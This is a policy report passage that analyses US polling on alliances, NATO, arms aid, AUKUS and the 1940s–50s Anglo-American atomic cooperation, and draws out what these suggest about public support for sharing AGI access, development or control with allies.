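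The six-point gap is too small to rely on. YouGov gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for the full sample, which implies about 5.9 points for each half and about 8.4 for the difference between them. The result is consistent with a modest norm of reciprocity or with none, but an effect as large as Hyman and Sheatsley's is very unlikely.

Fifty-four percent of respondents thought the United States should help if allies asked, 10 percent thought it shouldn't, and 36 percent weren't sure. The question didn't specify which allies were asking or what for, so "not sure" is a sensible answer. Fifty-three percent thought allies should help the United States, and 16 percent thought they shouldn't. Many respondents were surely thinking of Iran, since the war was in its first weeks, so their answers were partly about that war. That would explain why Democrats were more likely to want the United States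 to help allies (60 percent) than to want allies to help the United States (39 percent), while Republicans leaned the other way (58 and 73 percent).

YouGov also found that 57 percent said allies need American help, while 44 percent said the United States needs theirs. An administration that presented giving allies a stake in AGI as a fair trade would first have to persuade much of the public that the allies have something the country needs. That case should be easier to make for the Dutch and Taiwanese firms that American chipmaking depends on than for allies in general, but no poll cited here has tested this.

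Americans don't seem to support alliances mainly because they expect allies to defend the United States. In July 2025, 62 percent told the Chicago Council they were at least somewhat confident that European allies would come to the country's defense if it were attacked, and 51 percent said the same of Asian allies. By June 2026, confidence in European allies had fallen 15 points, to 47 percent. Support for maintaining or increasing the commitment to NATO fell only 5 points over roughly the same period. Confidence fell most among Democrats, by 24 points, yet they remain NATO's strongest supporters.

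One explanation is that Americans blame the current quarrel on their own government. The allies were angry about American threats to annex Greenland and about being told too late of the Iran campaign, and Washington was angry that they didn't help more in it. Fifty-one percent of Americans expected relations with Europe to improve under a new president, and only 12 percent thought them damaged beyond repair. If so, Americans doubt whether Europe would help this administration in particular. Europeans weighing an American offer on AGI would likewise doubt whether this administration would help them, which would give them a reason to wait for the next election.

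### Whether allies pay enough

The most familiar complaint about allies is that they pay too little, and Hoff, at the Reagan Institute, thinks this explains much of the hostility to NATO. Rasmussen Reports found in July 2026 that many voters who like the alliance still don't believe America's allies are doing enough for it. If Hoff is right, skeptics should become less hostile when they learn that the allies are paying more.

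In November 2025, the Reagan Institute told the 849 respondents who wanted to leave NATO about the 5 percent spending pledge, then asked them again whether they supported withdrawal. Eighteen percent switched to opposing it. Seventy-eight percent still wanted to leave, though more than half of those supported leaving only "somewhat".

People who think Europe has been freeloading for decades have little reason to believe a promise to spend more over the next decade. But by June 2026, the European allies and Canada had raised their defense spending by 20 percent. The Reagan Institute then tested five reasons for staying in NATO on half of its 1,254 respondents. Sixty percent said the increase in allied spending made them more likely to support American membership, the weakest result of the five, though only by a few points. The strongest reason, at 66 percent, was that allies strengthen America's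 defense industry and give it "greater access to military manufacturing, technology, and equipment".

That last result is the closest these polls come to an argument for building technology with allies, and it rests on what allies would contribute. The ranking deserves little weight, though, because people who already support a policy tend to say that every reason a pollster offers makes them more supportive. All five reasons scored between 60 and 66 percent, close to the 63 percent who already had a favorable view of NATO.

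The complaint about money is clearer in people's views on American troops. In the same June survey, 43 percent wanted a larger military presence in Europe to deter Russia, and 46 percent wanted a smaller one so that Europeans would take on more of their own defense. The Chicago Council, polling within days of this, found that 60 percent favored maintaining or increasing the number of troops in Germany, and 63 percent favored this in Poland. But the Reagan question did not include the option of keeping troop levels the same, which 54 percent chose for Germany. It shows which way people lean when they have to choose, and they are about evenly split. Half of the well-briefed respondents in the Maryland program favored a compromise between defending Europe and pressing it to do more, in which the United States would stay in NATO but match low European spending with cuts of its own.

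If allies paid their share of the costs, that would likely remove one objection to sharing AGI with them but persuade few of the people who object. Someone who wants the US to leave NATO even if Europe more than doubles its defense spending probably objects to something other than the cost.

### How much a promise counts

Some evidence suggests that Americans treat an alliance as more than a bargain. In a June 2026 Reagan Institute survey, 53 percent of respondents favored taking over Greenland for its critical minerals and a better foothold in the Arctic. Later in the survey, the institute told half of the respondents that Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO ally, and asked them to choose between trying to acquire the island and leaving it alone because the United States already has the access it needs. Of that group, 33 percent chose trying to acquire it and 63 percent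 chose leaving it alone.

The 20-point difference suggests that many people who want something of strategic value will give it up if they can get most of the benefit through an ally. Loyalty to Denmark can't explain all of the difference, because the second question also gave a practical reason for restraint. Some people who would like to have Greenland may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

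In *Military Alliances and Public Support for War* (2021), the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks isolated the effect of a promise to defend another country on public support for war. Ordinary polls can't do this, because the United States has mostly promised to defend countries that Americans already like or need. Tomz and Weeks had people read about a country that had been invaded by its neighbor. They randomly varied whether the United States had a treaty with the victim, how much intervention would cost, how much was at stake for the United States and whether the victim was a democracy.

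Reading about a treaty greatly increased people's support for sending American forces. The treaty mattered most when the war would be expensive, the stakes were low or the victim was not a democracy. People who read about a treaty also worried more about the United States' reputation if it stayed out and felt more strongly that it had a moral duty to help.

This is awkward for the narrow-room view, on which support for allies ought to drain away as the cost rises. It also fits the polls. When the Reagan Institute explains that NATO members must respond to an attack on any of them, 72 percent would use military force, while only 54 percent told YouGov that the United States should help allies who asked. (That comparison is rough, because YouGov's respondents were far more likely to say they weren't sure, and fewer of them said no.)

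Tomz and Weeks measured whether people would keep a promise their country had already made, not whether they would support making one. If the finding applied to AGI, which nobody has tested, an agreement to share it would be easier to defend once it was signed than to get signed, and a later president who wanted to break it would face some public opposition. The sense of duty might be weaker, though, because the people in the experiment were thinking about a country under invasion, which is much more sympathetic than an ally that wants its contractual share of an AI company's profits.

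## Differences between parties, within the Republican Party and between generations

An agreement to share AGI would probably have to survive a change of party in the White House, so it matters whether support for alliances comes from both parties or mostly from one. In 1974 it came from both, with 60 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats telling the Chicago Council they wanted to keep or increase the commitment to NATO. In 1986 Republicans were more supportive, at 83 percent compared with 65 percent of Democrats.

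By 2002 Democrats had overtaken Republicans in support for the US commitment to NATO, and they have remained more supportive since. The partisan gap was 7 points that year, 17 in 2016 and 20 in 2024. Smeltz and Kafura (2025), in *Americans Endorse US Commitment to NATO, Though GOP Support Has Dipped*, reported a gap of 32 points, the widest the Council had recorded on this question, with 91 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans wanting to keep or increase the commitment. The 12-point jump in one year could partly be sampling error, but the gap was still 31 points in June 2026 (86 and 55 percent). The gap has widened since 2022 because Republican support fell by 20 points while Democratic support fell by 4.

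In *The Growing Partisan Divide on US Foreign Policy*, the Council's report on its fifty years of surveys, Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues describe a similar history for foreign policy in general. They find that majorities across the political spectrum have supported alliances and an active American role in the world throughout. But the parties have moved apart on how to apply those principles, especially since 2015, and now disagree about whether the country should act with others or alone.

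### Gaps in degree and gaps in direction

Most people in both parties wanted to keep or increase the commitment to NATO, so the 32-point gap is less serious than it sounds. Democrats were more enthusiastic, with 45 percent wanting to increase the commitment, compared with 7 percent of Republicans. A gap that puts most Democrats on one side and most Republicans on the other is more dangerous for a long agreement, even if it is smaller, because a new president can reverse the policy and please most of their own voters.

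The parties tend to take opposite sides when a question mentions giving something up. Smeltz and Kafura asked whether the United States should be more willing to make decisions with its allies, even if it sometimes has to go along with a policy that isn't its first choice. Wike, Schulman and colleagues (2026), in *Most Americans Now Say U.S. Foreign Policy Ignores the Interests of Other Countries*, asked about compromising with other countries in general. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Reckless Peacemaker?* (2025) covers the related question of whether the country should follow rules set by international organizations. The table lists these three results below two from the Chicago Council's June 2026 poll, on the benefits of alliances and the strength that the European alliance brings.

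| Share who agree | Democrats (%) | Independents (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances benefit the United States | 76 | 67 | 66 |
| The alliance with Europe makes the United States stronger | 61 | 49 | 55 |
| Decide with allies, even if the policy is sometimes second-best | 79 | 60 | 38 |
| Consider other countries' interests, even if that means compromise | 84 | counted with the parties | 45 |
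| Follow the rules of international organizations | 80 | 52 | 37 |

None of these questions was about AI, but giving allies a vote on when to deploy AGI looks much more like the questions about compromise than the ones about whether alliances are good. Giving allies access to a model, which Washington could withdraw, is closer to ordinary support for an alliance. If people reason the same way about AGI, Republicans and Democrats would differ in how much they support giving allies access, but would take opposite sides on giving them a vote.

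Americans don't seem more willing to compromise with other countries when a survey question calls them "allies". In November 2025, 62 percent said the United States should take its allies' interests into account even if it meant compromising with them, according to the Pew Research Center's *How foreign policy values and issues cut across the political typology groups* (2026). Four months later, when Wike and colleagues asked about "other countries", 65 percent agreed.

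Independents were less likely than members of either party to call alliances a "very effective" way to achieve foreign policy goals in July 2025 (48 percent, compared with 53 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats). But only 17 percent of independents told the Chicago Council that Washington should mostly decide alone on major foreign policy, closer to the Democrats' 10 percent than to the Republicans' 38 percent. In the Reagan Institute's *Summer Survey 2026* (2026), 47 percent of independents viewed NATO favorably, down from 60 percent in November, but independents are a small group in that survey, so some of the drop may be noise.

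### Two polls of Republicans that seem to disagree

In late March 2026, 60 percent of Republicans told Pew that the United States benefits "not too much" or "not at all" from NATO membership, while 38 percent saw a great deal or a fair amount of benefit. *Republicans have become less likely to say NATO membership benefits the U.S.* (Pew Research Center, 2026) describes this as the first Republican majority for the negative view in Pew's surveys. A majority of conservative Republicans, 57 percent, already held that view a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2025). Yet ten weeks after the 2026 survey, 55 percent of Republicans told the Chicago Council that the alliance with Europe puts the United States in a stronger position in the world.

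Most of this contradiction comes from the answers each survey offered. Pew asked how much the country benefits and offered four amounts. The Council asked whether the alliance makes the country stronger, weaker or neither. A Republican who thinks NATO helps a little could answer "not too much" to Pew and "stronger" to the Council. Pew also didn't offer "no difference", the answer 36 percent of Republicans gave the Council, and they would probably have picked one of Pew's two low amounts. Together with the one in ten or so who said "weaker", they would account for about 45 of Pew's 60 percent. The other 15 could easily be people who see a small benefit.

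At most about 26 percent of Republicans can have said "not at all" in the Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026). Twelve percent of all Americans gave that answer, and Republicans made up 46 percent of the sample, so the share would be about 26 percent (12 ÷ 46) even if everyone who gave it was a Republican. "Little or nothing" accurately summarizes the answers of 60 percent of Republicans, but more than half of them, at least 34 percent of all Republicans, must have said "not too much".

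The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked how much NATO membership benefits American security. In its survey of February and March 2026, 34 percent of Republicans said the benefit was at least moderate, close to Pew's 38 percent.

Whether a question names NATO may also affect the answers. Pew asked about NATO, while the Council asked about "the US alliance with Europe". In June 2025 the Council did mention NATO, asking whether cooperation among its members makes the United States more safe, less safe or makes no difference. Among Republicans, 43 percent said more safe and 47 percent said no difference. The share saying more safe was 12 points lower than the 55 percent who said "stronger" a year later, though the two terms don't mean quite the same thing. Even so, 55 percent of Republicans wanted to keep or increase the commitment to NATO in June 2026, so the name does not put off most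 of them.

The surveys' dates explain less of the difference, because Republicans would have had to become more favorable to NATO between March and June, and there is little sign that they did. In the Reagan Institute's surveys, the share of Republicans with a favorable view of NATO fell from 60 percent in November 2025 to 52 percent in the survey that ended on June 3.

The difference in samples can't explain much of the gap either. Pew counts "leaners", independents who say they lean toward a party, as members of that party, while the Council counts only people who call themselves Republicans. If leaners made up a third of Pew's Republicans and the rest matched the Council's 55 percent, only about 4 percent of the leaners could have seen much benefit in NATO, which is hard to believe.

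The share of Republicans who see at least a fair amount of benefit from NATO has fallen 11 points from 49 percent in 2025. Pew asked the same question on the same panel both times, and the drop is too large to attribute to wording. Republicans do value NATO less than they did, but this doesn't show that most of them think the alliance is worthless or want to leave it.

Wording makes an even bigger difference when the question is about leaving NATO. When the Reagan Institute asked whether people would support or oppose withdrawing, 56 percent of Republicans supported it. In the same month, the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights asked voters whether the country should remain or withdraw, and Republicans preferred remaining by 46 percent to 39, according to Beecher Local's *POLL* (2026). When Smeltz and Kafura offered four options in 2025, 31 percent of Republicans wanted to decrease the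 commitment to NATO and only 8 percent wanted to withdraw entirely. Republican opinion soured over the following year, but hardly enough to explain the difference between 8 and 56 percent.

The paradox that Hoff found among MAGA Republicans extends to the party as a whole. Phillips (2026), in *Most Trump supporters still back NATO despite years of Trump's criticism*, reports that 64 percent of Republicans in the Reagan survey said keeping the United States in NATO matters to its security. Since 56 percent support ending membership, at least about a fifth of Republicans must hold both views. Perhaps they want to threaten to leave, or they hadn't thought about the two questions together.

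### Trump's supporters and other Republicans

In an earlier round of its survey, the Annenberg center asked Republicans whether they mainly supported Trump, mainly supported the party, supported both equally or supported neither. Among those who mainly supported the party, 59 percent said it was at least moderately important to stay in NATO, compared with 38 percent of those who supported both equally and 28 percent of those who mainly supported Trump. Annenberg notes that these groups are small. But even with just 100 people in each, the margin of error on the 31-point difference between the party's supporters and Trump's would be about 14 points before weighting.

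*Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey* (Shaw, Anderson and Classen, 2026) appears to show the reverse. In it, 76 percent of MAGA Republicans want the United States to be "more engaged and take the lead" in international events, compared with 60 percent of other Republicans. The share of all Republicans who want this rose from 48 percent in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, to 71 percent in June 2026, when 55 percent of Democrats did.

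But the same MAGA Republicans are much more likely than other Republicans to support leaving NATO. In June, 63 percent of them supported withdrawal, compared with 38 percent of other Republicans. Support had risen since November by 14 points among MAGA Republicans and by only 2 points among other Republicans. The most likely explanation is that MAGA Republicans associate "engaged" more with American power than with working with allies. Seventy-two percent of them would rather the United States act decisively before threats grow than show restraint, compared with 45 percent of other Republicans. The Chicago Council also found Republicans evenly divided on how to use military force, with 36 percent preferring that the country act alone and 35 percent preferring an allied or United Nations operation.

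This roughly matches the nationalist voter Trubowitz and Burgoon describe, who likes military strength and dislikes pooling sovereignty. An administration could badly misread such voters. They might support a plan for America to lead the world in AGI but object to giving allies a vote in it.

Some Republicans might support a shared project with allies, but Pew's political typology suggests they are the ones least attached to Trump. Pew sorted 10,357 adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about politics and values. Two of the groups, the No Apologies Right and the Faith First Conservatives, support Trump most strongly. Overwhelming majorities of both say the United States should follow its own interests even when its allies strongly disagree, and at least seven in ten have an unfavorable view of NATO. The other two groups with more Republicans than Democrats, the Pragmatic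 and Polite Right and the Unconventional Right, mostly accept compromise with allies and view NATO favorably.

### Younger and older Republicans

Older Republicans now have the least favorable views of NATO. *Republicans' Views of Some Countries and International Organizations Differ Widely by Age* (Schulman and Miner, 2026) shows that they have become less positive over time. The gap between older and younger Republicans wasn't statistically significant in 2022, according to *Pew finds wide age divides among Republicans* (2026), a local news report on that analysis. By March 2026, 34 percent of Republicans aged 50 and over had a favorable view of the alliance, compared with 49 percent of younger ones.

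The age pattern is reversed among Democrats, with 80 percent of the older group and 71 percent of the younger group viewing NATO favorably. The partisan gap is therefore 46 points among older Americans and 22 points among younger ones.

Even young MAGA Republicans like NATO fairly well. The Reagan Institute made a point of interviewing extra members of this group, 338 in all under the age of 30. Sixty-two percent viewed the alliance favorably, against 48 percent of all MAGA Republicans, and 56 percent wanted more American troops in Europe to deter Russia, against 43 percent. (As many of them, 56 percent, also supported leaving NATO, so they are no more consistent than their elders.)

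There is only weak evidence that support for the allies will grow as younger Republicans replace older ones. A survey compares people of different ages on one date, and today's young Republicans may come to think like their parents. The age gap also seems to have opened because older Republicans changed their minds, and they could change them back under another leader.

Younger people also care less about the country's role in the world. In November 2025, 39 percent of adults under 30 told the Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to take an active role in world affairs, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. Younger Republicans are also less interested in military dominance. Forty-three percent of those under 50 told Pew that it is extremely or very important for the United States to be the only military superpower, compared with 63 percent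 of older Republicans.

Younger Republicans are also much less afraid of China. In January 2026, 29 percent of Republicans under 35 called it an enemy, compared with 55 percent of those 50 and over. Most of the younger group called it a "competitor" instead. If an administration justified sharing AGI as a way to beat China, it might persuade older Republicans, who are the most skeptical of NATO, more than younger ones, who like NATO more.

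### Which partners each party prefers

The parties disagree more about Europe than about Asia. In July 2025, 81 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans said that alliances in Europe benefit the United States. For alliances in East Asia, the figures were 74 and 68 percent. This may be partly because Republicans are more worried about China, which 66 percent of them see as a critical threat, compared with 44 percent of both Democrats and independents (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026). A project built around Japan and South Korea would probably divide the parties less than one built around Germany and the Netherlands.

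Republicans' views also differ between European countries. In June 2026, 60 percent of Republicans wanted to maintain the number of American troops in Poland, compared with 49 percent of Democrats. But 26 percent of Republicans wanted to reduce the number in Germany, compared with 16 percent of Democrats. Poland, which borders Russia, spends an unusually large share of its GDP on defense, so these results are consistent with the idea that Republicans favor allies that spend more on defense, though respondents weren't asked for their reasons.

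Israel would be the most divisive partner. In June 2026, 68 percent of Republicans but only 37 percent of Democrats supported sending it weapons, even though about two-thirds of each party had said in 2025 that alliances in the Middle East benefit the United States. Republicans are also divided by age. In May 2026, 68 percent of those aged 50 and over had a favorable view of the Israeli government, compared with 28 percent of those under 35. An administration that included Israel would risk losing support from Democrats immediately and from younger Republicans later.

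### An offer that has to outlast a president

The order in which the parties hold power could matter a good deal. If a Republican administration offered allies a stake in AGI, a Democratic successor would inherit the kind of agreement Democratic voters tend to like. They might object mainly to who made it, since only 11 percent of Democrats trust Trump to make good decisions about working with NATO, compared with 62 percent of Republicans. If a Democratic administration gave allies a vote, a Republican successor could cancel it, probably with the support of most Republican voters.

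Members of both parties have also been somewhat more willing to compromise with allies when the other party held the presidency, although the Republican changes are small. In 2020, under Trump, 84 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told the Chicago Council that the United States should be more willing to make decisions with allies, even if that means settling for a second-best policy. The figures were 71 and 46 percent in 2024, under Biden, and 79 and 38 percent in 2025, after Trump returned. The Institute for Global Affairs similarly found that the share of Republicans who think a president should get congressional approval before military action fell from 77 to 50 percent after Trump returned to office.

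For AGI, this suggests that each party's voters would be somewhat less willing to accept an allied veto while their own president was in office. That would be a bigger problem for a Republican president, because most Democrats accepted the trade-off even under Biden, while fewer than half of Republicans accepted it under either president.

A Republican successor might still find it easier to shrink an agreement than to end it. When offered both options, far more Republicans chose to decrease the commitment to NATO than to withdraw. If they felt the same way about an AGI agreement, the successor would be under pressure to give allies less, for example by delaying their access to new models or cutting their share of the profits. Allies that already held the model weights, or had learned to build the systems themselves, would lose less from such cuts.

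## Whether support extends to weapons and nuclear technology

The United States can send an ally missiles, teach it to build them, or give it a say in when to fire American ones. Each commits the country to something different, but polls on "support" for an ally often don't distinguish between them. The three acts correspond loosely to three of the stakes in AGI. Access to a model is closest to receiving a finished weapon, joint development to learning how to build one, and a vote or veto to having a say in when to fire American ones. One difference is that Washington can cut off an API overnight but can't take back a missile.

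### Finished weapons

In November 2023, the Reagan Institute found strong support for arming Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Harris (2023) reported the results in *Poll finds strong support for arming Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan* while Congress was negotiating a large aid package. In its survey after the 2026 midterms, the Institute found that support had declined for sending weapons to Ukraine and military equipment to Taiwan.

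Most Americans no longer support sending weapons to Israel. *ABD'de İsrail'e silah gönderilmesine karşı çıkanlar 2024'ten bu yana ilk kez çoğunlukta*, a report on the same survey by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts support at 44 percent and opposition at 50 percent. It was the first time opponents had outnumbered supporters since the institute began asking in May 2024. Among people under 30, 35 percent were in favor and 60 percent against, according to The Jerusalem Post. Yet 58 percent of all respondents still called Israel an ally, and 61 percent thought its security mattered to America's own. So at least about one American in seven considers Israel an ally but does not support sending it weapons.

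In a Chicago Council poll from November 20–22, 2026, 49 percent of Americans supported sending additional arms and military supplies to Ukraine, down from 58 percent in July (Smeltz 2026, *Fewer Americans Support Providing Economic and Military Aid to Ukraine*). If both polls interviewed about 1,000 people, the margin of error on the change is about 4.4 points, so the drop is almost certainly real. Support for economic aid fell from 59 to 53 percent.

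Smeltz suggests that Donald Trump's efforts to normalize relations with Russia, warnings that the Iran war had run down American weapons stockpiles, and the length of the war in Ukraine may have contributed. Concern about stockpiles can't explain everything, because support for increasing sanctions on Russia, which don't use up weapons, fell from 68 to 59 percent over the same months.

Few Americans seem to have shifted their sympathies from Ukraine to Russia. YouGov's *Support for sending military aid to Ukraine has fallen*, from October 2026, found that 66 percent of registered voters sympathized more with Ukraine and 3 percent more with Russia. Evidently, people can still want a country to win while becoming less supportive of sending it military aid.

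Another question in the Council's November poll suggests more support. Thirty percent wanted to maintain American military assistance to Ukraine and 31 percent wanted to increase it. But Congress has passed no major new aid since Trump returned to office, and Smeltz thinks some respondents may wrongly believe the United States is still supplying Kyiv directly. Respondents who chose "maintain" might want much more aid than Ukraine now gets, or might be content with the current level. The same ambiguity affects YouGov's poll of April 17–20, 2026, in which a majority favored giving Ukraine the same amount of aid or more.

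American support for defending Taiwan depends heavily on what a pollster asks people to commit to. In November, seven in ten Americans told the Reagan Institute that it is important for the American military to defend the island against Chinese aggression. In May, fewer than 40 percent supported sending forces to help defend it if it came under attack, according to *Allies and partners poll 2026* (2026) from the United States Studies Centre, a research center at the University of Sydney. The polls were six months apart, but calling Taiwan's defense important is also a much smaller commitment than supporting the use of troops.

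Probably little of this applies to AGI. None of the three countries has a defense treaty with the United States, two are at war, and the third is under threat of war. Many respondents must have been answering a question about the war. The argument from scarcity would also be weaker for AI, since Britain can use a model without depriving the United States of it, although doing so takes up computing power that somebody else could use.

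The speed of the change seems more relevant. Support for arming Ukraine fell 9 points in about four months. An agreement that needed a yearly vote in Congress to keep allies supplied with AI would be much more exposed to swings like that than one that handed over model weights or know-how at the start.

### Knowledge, and a pact few people have heard of

AUKUS is a better test of whether Americans would share know-how. Under this 2021 pact, the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and the three countries are also working together on other military technology, including AI. The United States had previously shared its naval reactor technology only with Britain.

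Most Americans knew little about AUKUS two years after its announcement. In the Reagan Institute's *2023 National Defense Survey* (2023), 45 percent had heard nothing at all about it, 29 percent had heard "not much", 15 percent had heard "some", and 6 percent had heard "quite a bit".

The institute then described the pact and asked whether people supported changing American regulations to make it easier to share sensitive technologies with Britain and Australia. Fifty-eight percent supported the change and 22 percent opposed it. This is one of the few direct questions about sharing military technology with named allies.

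The description probably raised support for the pact. It told people that the pact was "designed to counter growing Chinese power", and in the same survey 77 percent called China an enemy. The partners also had the two highest ratings among the 13 countries listed, with 85 percent calling Britain an ally and 83 percent calling Australia one. Respondents heard that existing rules made sharing difficult, but nothing about secrets leaking or about Australia being due to buy American submarines while the US Navy has fewer than it wants.

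Support was higher, at 68 percent, among the 21 percent who had heard at least something about AUKUS. That implies support of about 55 percent among everyone else:

(58 − 0.21 × 68) ÷ 0.79 ≈ 55.

Roughly three-quarters of those who supported easing the rules had heard little or nothing about the pact before the pollster explained it. The 13-point difference between the groups is probably more than sampling error. If half the sample answered this question, as with most questions in the survey, the margin of error is about 6 points before weighting.

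The link between awareness of AUKUS and support for it does not show that learning about the pact makes people like it. People who had heard of it presumably follow the news more closely and may already have viewed Australia and Britain more favorably. The pattern is also what John Zaller's theory predicts for a policy that leaders of both parties broadly support, as they did AUKUS.

Support was much lower when the United States Studies Centre asked a plainer question in May 2026. Of its 1,000 American respondents, 34 percent thought it was a good idea for Australia to have nuclear-powered submarines. Between 10 and 20 percent disagreed in each of the four countries surveyed, so about half of Americans took neither side. About half were also unsure whether AUKUS makes Asia safer.

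The 58 and 34 percent figures are not directly comparable, because the polls asked about different things and one of them gave respondents a reason to say yes. The results are much closer if the undecided are set aside. Supporters were 73 percent of those who took a side in the Reagan survey, and between 63 and 77 percent in the Australian center's poll, depending on how many Americans disagreed. Among people with an opinion, roughly two or three to one favor the sharing, but the public as a whole has no strong view either way.

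Support for the alliance itself is much stronger. Americans were ten times as likely to tell the United States Studies Centre that their alliance with Australia makes the United States more secure as to say the opposite, and majorities of both Trump and Harris voters agreed that it does. But only a third said the alliance's best-known project is a good idea. Even when few Americans dislike an ally, many may not support giving it a particular technology.

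Only 31 percent of Australians were confident that their country would receive the submarines the United States has promised, and 46 percent were uncertain. An ally offered a part in developing AGI would have to decide whether to contribute money when the United States might take a decade to keep its promise, and the ally's voters could well be harder to convince than American voters.

Joint development of AGI would presumably mean foreign scientists working on American secrets. The Reagan Institute asked a related question in its 2023 survey. It told respondents that the military and defense companies believed they needed more skilled immigrants for high-tech national security jobs, then asked about admitting more of them. Sixty-two percent were in favor and 33 percent against. Republicans were fairly evenly split, 51 percent to 44 percent.

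Of the arguments the institute tested for this, the one respondents most often called a "very good reason" (36 percent) was that it would give the United States an advantage over its rivals by having the best people work for it rather than for China or Russia. An assurance that intelligence agencies know how to vet immigrants was close behind, at 31 percent. The immigrants would be coming to live in America, which is different from sending American knowledge abroad. A joint project that kept its laboratories in the United States would resemble this case more than AUKUS does.

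Neither AUKUS question covers sharing control. Australia would command its own submarines, and the United States would keep sole control of the rest of its fleet.

### The atomic bomb and Britain, 1943 to 1958

The closest historical case, which does involve control, is the Manhattan Project, the American program to make an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Many people thought the bomb would be decisive, and scientists from Britain, an American ally, helped build it, including at the project's laboratory in Los Alamos.

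The Quebec Agreement of August 1943, a document of about two pages, was remarkably generous to Britain. It gave Britain access to secret information and a part in developing the bomb. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill also promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else, or pass information about it to anyone else, without the other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over its use. The president would decide what share, if any, Britain should have in commercial benefits after the war.

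Public opinion had no part in this, because the agreement was secret. Most members of Congress didn't know about it either.

Americans learned of the atomic bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Three days later, Harry Truman told them that it was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world" and that Britain and the United States would not reveal the secret of making it until there was a way to control it. Later that month, Gallup asked whether the new United Nations Security Council should control the bomb or the United States should keep control. Seventy-three percent wanted the United States to keep control, 14 percent preferred the Security Council and 13 percent had no opinion.

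Foreign policy polls are rarely more lopsided than this, but the result doesn't measure opinion about allies in the sense this report uses the word. The Soviet Union had a seat on the Security Council, so people who rejected that option may have been refusing to give the bomb to Stalin. Truman had just described Britain as one of the two countries that already held the secret. Respondents had also heard his view about two weeks before the poll, so it is hard to separate their opinions from his.

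Some of them may also not have fully understood the choice. Eberhart (2020), in an article first printed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1947, reported that 98 percent of Americans had heard of the bomb by August 1946, but some of these people had never heard of the United Nations. A question about handing the bomb to the Security Council would have meant little to them beyond giving it away. *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948) presented the research at book length, based on a report for a committee of the Social Science Research Council. The interviews took place in June and August 1946, before and after the American atomic tests at Bikini Atoll.

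Almost everyone knew about the atomic bomb, but very few considered it the country's most important problem. In October 1945, barely two months after the public learned of the bomb, Gallup asked what would be the most important problem facing the country over the next year. Forty-two percent said jobs, 32 percent said strikes and labor troubles, and 7 percent said working out world peace. Two percent said controlling the atomic bomb, the same share that said food shortages.

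Opinion also looked different when the question covered every country's weapons. In August 1946, Gallup asked whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including the United States. Fifty-four percent said yes and 24 percent said no, although in principle this would have meant giving up far more than the bomb.

The two questions presented the sacrifice differently, which probably explains the difference in responses better than Americans becoming more internationalist in a year. In the world-government question, every country gave up its forces together, whereas in the earlier one the United States alone gave up something that no other country had.

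Congress settled the matter in the meantime. Early in 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed that August, put the technology under a government monopoly and cut off the exchange of atomic information with every other country, including Britain. Brien McMahon, the senator who sponsored the act, later told Churchill that the act would have been different if Congress had known about the Quebec Agreement.

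The British veto remained in force for about a year and a half after the act passed. In 1947, senior senators, including the Republican Arthur Vandenberg, were appalled to learn that a foreign government could block the use of the American bomb. In January 1948, Britain gave up its right of consent in return for a limited exchange of information. When Truman said during the Korean War that use of the bomb was under consideration, Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington but did not get a written promise that the United States would consult Britain.

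Voters did not know about the veto, so they had not objected to it. A few senators ended it, which fits Elizabeth Saunders's account of presidents as answering first to insiders. The senators may well have been right about how the public would react, but nobody tested this.

Sharing resumed in stages. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and Britain tested its own in 1952. Congress loosened the act a little in 1954. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and within three weeks President Dwight Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to allow closer atomic cooperation. Congress amended the act the next summer to permit this cooperation with allies that had already made substantial progress on atomic weapons, which in practice meant Britain. The United States and Britain signed an agreement on July 3, 1958,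 covering weapons information and the sale of a submarine reactor.

The polls from 1945 and 1946 can't show whether the public changed its mind before policy changed. By 1958, though, the main reasons for refusing to share nuclear technology had gone. The United States no longer had a monopoly to protect from Moscow, and Britain had shown that it could build bombs without help. Eisenhower also acted within weeks of Sputnik, which suggests that he was responding to events rather than to a gradual change in opinion. Most Americans may still have opposed sharing, but that didn't prevent it. If they had come to accept it, the Soviet tests and Sputnik probably did more to persuade them than any campaign for the agreement.

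Britain never recovered its general veto, but it did get a narrower one over the 60 American Thor missiles stationed on its soil from 1959 to 1963, which neither government could launch without the other. That kind of control was easier to defend to Americans because hosting the missiles would have made Britain a target.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like Britain in 1945, the allies whose firms make the equipment and chips that American AI companies need have contributed something essential. Truman told Americans on the day of the Hiroshima bombing that British scientists had worked on the bomb with American ones, but Congress still ended nuclear cooperation with Britain a year later. Telling voters what allies have contributed to AI might therefore not be enough to secure those allies a stake in it.

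AI and the bomb differ greatly in who owns them. Under Truman, the American government owned the bomb, the plants that made its materials and, by law, the information. Private companies develop today's leading AI systems and already sell access to customers in allied countries. An administration that offered allies access to AGI might therefore be continuing an ordinary business rather than revealing a secret, which voters could find less alarming. But to offer allies a share of the profits or a vote on deployment, it would first need some claim on the companies.

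China is also closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons in 1945. The Soviet Union was then four years from its first nuclear test, and Americans could believe that refusing to share the bomb would keep the Soviets from getting it. China already has capable AI systems and is improving them quickly. Withholding AI from Britain or Japan would do little to slow that progress, although a leak from an allied laboratory could still help China catch up.

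Another difference is that people asked about atomic bombs in 1945 had little to consider besides war, while a question about AGI also concerns jobs, wages, prices and who gets rich.

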